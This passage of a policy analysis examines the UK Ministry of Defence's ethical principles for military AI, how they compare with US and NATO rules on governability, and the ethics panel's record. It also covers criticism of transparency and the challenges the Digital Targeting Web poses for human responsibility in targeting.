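| Understanding | Audit of the system or its outputs | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | Understandable applications, with reviewable methods and sources |
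| Bias | Bias and other harms | Bias only | Bias only |
| Reliability | Expected performance within acceptable parameters | Testing within explicit, well-defined uses | As in the US, with certification |
| Switching off | No explicit requirement | Separate principle | Separate principle |

The UK's principles are the broadest on harm. Neither of the other sets has a counterpart to human-centricity, and their principles on bias don't cover other harms. The American principles are stricter on understanding. They require methods, data sources and design procedures that people can audit, so an audit of outputs alone would not be enough.

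### No British "governability"

The most important difference is in what happens when a system goes wrong in use. The American principle "governable" requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO's "governability" is nearly identical but also requires appropriate interaction between human and machine.

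Annex A has no explicit equivalent. The responsibility principle has the closest wording. It requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life and the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes. Staff may also need to know a system's potential "fail states", and those responsible must set safeguards. A sensible duty holder would probably refuse a weapon that nobody could switch off, but would be relying on their own judgement, whereas an American official could cite a written requirement. In the ship example, the difference would matter if the system fired at an airliner by mistake, because the American wording calls for the means to notice the error and stop the system before it fires again.

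The UK has accepted governability as a member of NATO, whose principles are a commitment by "Allies and NATO". The alliance describes them as a baseline for members, while noting that some already had national principles. The UK later published its own set without governability. NATO has also confirmed that all six of its principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI.

American policy on weapons is much more detailed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, repeats the 2020 principles and requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or seek further operator input. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before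 they enter service.

The directive exempts systems that protect crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks from this senior review, but only if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The MOD uses almost the same situation to argue that live supervision may be unnecessary, but an unsupervised ship defence system would not qualify for the American exemption.

### The American and NATO texts in late 2026

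NATO's principles are still in use. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO wanted allied test centres to be able to check whether AI applications comply with them. NIF, the venture capital fund that NATO countries set up, appended them to its responsible investment strategy in July 2026 (NIF, 2026).

The American position is less settled. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that does not mention the 2020 principles. Its "Responsible AI" section calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line, and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

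The principles nevertheless remain formally in place. In its October 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO, the watchdog that reports to Congress, still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, the department would probably struggle to detect the unintended behaviour that the "governable" principle covers.

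The weapons directive may also change, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that requires the Pentagon to update it (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Three days after the memorandum, Senator Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that would make the 2020 principles, as they stood on 1 January 2025, legally binding for AI in autonomous weapons. It would also require clear procedures for operators to terminate and disable every function of such a weapon.

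## How strong are the principles?

The principles bind MOD staff as internal policy, but no outside body is responsible for enforcing them. Their strength therefore depends on how the MOD applies them, and much of the criticism since 2022 has been that outsiders can see little of how it does so.

### A panel member's case for a veto

Taddeo, the Oxford ethicist on the panel, gave the best-informed criticism in spring 2023, in evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Lord Browne asked how the MOD picked members, whether anyone had checked their interests, and whether the ministry funded any academic members' research. Taddeo replied that these were "very good questions, which the MOD should address", according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*. The question about funding applied to Taddeo, whose research the MOD's own laboratory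 helps to fund.

Taddeo said that a discussion of an hour and a half "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, and that the panel's members had so far only received drafts and commented on them. Taddeo wanted a separate board to oversee putting the principles into practice, with the power to veto or review operations. The board would itself have to be transparent and accountable.

Another part of the evidence, which Drone Wars UK quoted in 2023, explains the reasoning behind this. Taddeo compared the principles to those of a constitution, which are written in plain and very general language. Practitioners left to themselves might turn them into simple operational measures and forget that principles sometimes have to be balanced against each other. This worry is realistic, because a team building a ship's missile defences could complete a form for each of the five principles without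 ever discussing how many innocent aircraft it would risk hitting to stop one more missile.

A board with a veto over operations, such as the power to halt an attack, would share responsibility for the result, which would blur the clear accountability that the responsibility principle demands. Outside experts could also hardly meet fast enough to be useful. A veto before a system enters service would avoid most of these problems, and a power to review past operations would avoid nearly all of them. Reviews would also let someone outside the chain of command see how the principles work in practice.

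The MOD has not given the panel either power. Its members had preferred to stay informal, but Taddeo's proposal was for a different body, so their preference doesn't count against it.

The same Lords committee also heard from Paul Lincoln, by then the Second Permanent Secretary. In the transcript published by UK Parliament, Lincoln said he had overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the defence AI strategy. He also chaired the panel. The same official was therefore responsible for adopting AI quickly and for adopting it ethically, which gave the ethics work a powerful sponsor who was not independent.

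### Slow guidance and closed files

Drone Wars UK published its reading of the panel's first five sets of minutes in the summer of 2023. Under its terms of reference, the panel was to advise on the principles, a framework for implementing them, and the governance needed to make them effective. More than two years after the first meeting, the MOD had finished only the principles. Drone Wars UK blamed the ministry rather than the panel's members, who it said had "a keen appetite for their work".

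Officials had repeatedly called for a focus on implementation in meetings. In April 2023 they showed the panel a draft paper on it, and one member found that there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". Chris Moore-Bick, the official in charge of the work, accepted that it needed a clear goal for the end of that year. The guidance, JSP 936, was not published until November 2024, 29 months after the principles, and AI projects had continued throughout. Drone Wars UK was right about the pace of implementation.

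The group also thought, prematurely, that senior officials were losing interest, because a director general had chaired the April 2023 meeting, which came ten months after the previous one. Lincoln took the chair in September 2023, according to minutes released by the Ministry of Defence. The panel then met every four or five months until February 2025, after which it did not meet for more than nine months. The ministry had originally planned quarterly meetings, which would have meant about 20 by December 2025, but the panel had held only 11.

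The most quoted line in the released papers comes from July 2022, when a panel member argued that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that ethical principles which never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless. The notes give little context and don't name the speaker, who may only have meant that project teams would ignore rules they resented. But Drone Wars UK's point holds either way. In the same discussion, someone said that the armed forces needed constraints that met their legal and ethical obligations without impeding their "ability to fight effectively". The notes don't cover what should happen when constraints can't do both.

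Panel members returned to the subject in December 2025 and advised the MOD to present ethics as an "enabler" that provides clear boundaries, so that people can decide faster and with more confidence. This is a better version of the argument, because an engineer who knows what is forbidden can work freely on everything else. But it depends on clear boundaries, and most of the wording in Annex A is too flexible for an engineer to know where they are.

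The critics largely won on secrecy. At the panel's tenth meeting, Lincoln said that the ministry published minutes "as a matter of routine", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025). Taddeo had told the Lords that panel members raised the matter at every meeting, so the pressure came from inside as well as outside. However, officials no longer put initials beside members' remarks in the newer minutes, so a reader can't tell whether a warning came from a campaigner, an arms manufacturer or a civil servant.

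### Proposals from outside

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, responded within about a week of the policy's publication in June 2022. It wanted more detail on how the MOD would decide whether the risks of using AI outweighed the benefits. It also proposed that the MOD hire and train people in AI safety and ethics as well as building AI, set up an advisory panel on extreme risks, and consider the "three lines" model of risk management.

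In that model, the people running an activity manage its risks, specialists set the rules and monitor them, and auditors independent of both check that the arrangement works. The MOD now has something like the first two lines in its project teams and Responsible AI Senior Officers. The policy does not provide for an independent ethical audit, although the panel had discussed one in October 2021. The existing panel has moved some way towards considering extreme risks. In December 2025 members wanted the MOD to acknowledge developments pointing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) and their implications for human control.

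The Lords committee's report, *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), concluded that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be ambitious, safe and responsible. According to a briefing by POST (2026), Parliament's science and technology office, the committee also considered the effective integration of humans and AI in weapon systems "essential" for complying with international law. In early 2024 the government rejected the committee's request to adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon. Without an agreed definition, it is difficult to test the MOD's assurance that it has no fully autonomous weapons.

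### What gives the principles force inside the ministry

JSP 936 has probably strengthened the principles more than any other measure, because it turned them into instructions. A team that ignores Annex A is now disobeying a directive, rather than neglecting a policy statement as it would have been in 2022, and a Responsible AI Senior Officer has to answer for that. The panel has tried to help these officers. Several observed its February 2025 meeting, where participants stressed that they and senior commanders needed training, since people may know less about AI than they think.

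Participants at the same meeting raised a more awkward point about the reliability principle, which requires the MOD to show that its systems work. They said current benchmarks, which compare an AI system's performance with a human baseline, were "not yet effective" for testing a range of performances. They wanted tests designed for defence and for people and machines working together. If they were right, the MOD had committed itself to a standard of proof that its tests could not always meet, especially for "agentic" AI, the meeting's main subject, which pursues goals by taking actions of its own. Colosimo, the BAE Systems engineer on the panel, warned that "unbounded agency would create unbounded risk" and recommended independent safeguards and limits that operators define in advance.

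None of this allows an outsider to check whether a particular project complies. The officials who keep the panel's papers said in February 2025 that they planned to present an analysis of the ministry's "Responsible AI Assurance Statements" at the next meeting. This might have shown how well the organisations were doing, but the minutes of that meeting do not mention it. The senior officers' 2025 report is the ministry's account of itself. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) counts 26 important military AI programmes and reports that the MOD refused to give any details of three belonging to the RAF, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. These three may comply with all five principles, and the secrecy may be justified, but the public has to rely on the ministry's word for both.

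The minutes of the two 2025 meetings don't mention any project that the MOD stopped, delayed or redesigned because of the principles, though such cases may exist. In December, panel members suggested that the MOD publish case studies showing how it had applied the principles, what trade-offs arose and who made the decisions. A documented example of a rejected system would be the best answer to the critics, so it is a little surprising that the MOD has not produced one.

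### The refresh of 2025 and the panel's uncertain fate

The panel's meeting on 3 December 2025 was mainly about updating the 2022 policy. Moore-Bick told members that the context had changed since 2022 because of ChatGPT, rapid technical progress and the Strategic Defence Review, the government's 2025 plan for the armed forces. The update would "reaffirm" the ethical principles, and he asked how to strengthen the policy around them. According to the Ministry of Defence, members wanted the policy to cover agentic AI and cyber security, define AI clearly enough to prevent exaggerated claims about products, and perhaps stress how well the British approach fits NATO's principles. They also wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI, which was already a theme of the 2022 policy.

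Members criticised the Strategic Defence Review as a "missed opportunity" because it did not sufficiently recognise the MOD's responsibility for shaping the laws and norms on military AI. They also asked to meet more often, and the secretariat agreed to draw up a plan of future meetings. Tim Dafforn, the Chief Scientific Adviser, ran this meeting in place of the Director General for Transformation.

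The principles were still current some months after that discussion. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the MOD could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance. Pollard (2026), in *Armed Forces*, answered on 23 April that the ministry buys and deploys AI through rigorous procurement, assurance and governance processes, in line with its legal obligations and "our published Ethical Principles". The answer did little to explain what the principles would forbid.

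Then the MOD began to loosen some of those processes. Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development) followed in June 2026, with £100 million to speed up adoption. Ministers gave it "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to Drone Wars UK. Nothing suggests that they also exempted it from the ethical principles or the law. But Pollard had just said that the MOD upholds its principles through procurement and governance procedures. If a project skips some of those procedures, someone has to make sure that the ethical checks still happen.

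Spending has also grown. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) found that the Defence Investment Plan, the government's four-year spending plan, allocates over £5 billion to military AI systems and another £5 billion to drones. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement in August that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argued that rapid investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide unless the government adds safeguards such as mandatory testing and openness about implementation. The reliability principle already requires testing, so their proposal would mainly add enforcement and public disclosure. Both would help with systems trained on Ukrainian data, which may behave differently in another war.

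In autumn 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", and remarked that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics, although the old panel was also made up of experts. Drone Wars UK is probably right that a new group exists. The MOD's web page still described the panel as active and central to the work in August, but officials had probably not updated it. It named the Second Permanent Secretary as chair, although the MOD had told members eight months earlier that the future chair was undecided. The MOD may also have made the change after August. It is unclear whether the new group has inherited the panel's members, its remit or its practice of publishing minutes, which matter more than its name.

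### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web will be one of the hardest tests of the responsibility principle. This planned set of connected systems will link sensors, such as radars and drones, to "deciders" and then to weapons. The government promised a first version in 2026 and full delivery in 2027, and the Defence Investment Plan gives it £1.8 billion, up from the £1 billion announced in 2025. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July 2026 that the web would support decisions by "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems".

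Officially, people will make the decisions. POST describes the web as a support system for human operators and gives a hypothetical case in which drones approach a British base on an island. A ship shoots down some of them, and data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and send a jet. In POST's other example, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms it, and the system matches it to the best nearby weapon, but POST doesn't specify who approves the shot.

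The ministry's instructions to industry put more weight on speed. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) includes "Assume automation; prove trust" among its design criteria. It asks suppliers to design for operations at machine speed, with explainable outputs, audit trails that nobody can alter, and "policy-as-code", meaning rules written into the software and applied automatically. During the summer the *Financial Times* reported, in a headline that Drone Wars UK quoted, that the British military was looking at allowing lethal strikes without human approval. The MOD's policy could allow this if people set suitable limits beforehand. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* called that test of human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". This goes slightly too far, because the test does exclude a weapon on which nobody has set limits. But with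 no published minimum, outsiders would struggle to show that any real system had failed it.

An American strike in February 2026 shows why human approval may not be enough. On the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military site, but a wall had separated them for at least nine years. American forces were using Maven, an AI system that gathers intelligence and recommends targets, but people approved the targets. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Drone Wars UK summarised, staff had to reassess more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work had once taken weeks or months, and some expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Catching such mistakes was part of their own job.

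The panel had discussed this danger nearly three months before the strike. Its guest speaker in December 2025, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said that a false output from such a system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards should therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's outputs. Members added that earlier, less visible uses of AI can shape a targeting decision before it reaches anyone, and that the MOD should consider how to trace those uses.

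The responsibility principle, applied to the web, would require at least four things. The MOD would have to name who is responsible for each element, including the age and accuracy of the target data, the software that ranks targets, and the rules written into code. It would have to revisit those arrangements when it moved the system to a new setting. The duty holder would have to be satisfied that people had enough control for the risks involved. The people approving strikes would need enough time and information to refuse one.

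The last requirement is demanding. Ukraine reported that its comparable system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. One officer working around the clock to approve that many would have 43 seconds for each. Twenty officers on duty at all times would have about 14 minutes each, which might be enough to look at a recent photograph and notice a playground. The MOD could satisfy the letter of "human judgement" in both cases, so the number of people trained to decide may matter as much as the rule that there must be one. Audit trails would help investigators establish who approved what, but they would not give anyone more time to decide.

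It may also be difficult to find one person who can accept the system as a whole. The web has no fixed boundary, several companies will supply its parts, and the MOD intends to keep changing it throughout its life. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a "superstructure" whose success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus. The ministry's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and National Armaments Director Group lead it jointly. Joint leadership may suit a project of this size, but under the responsibility principle the MOD still has to say which of them is accountable if a target turns out to be a school.
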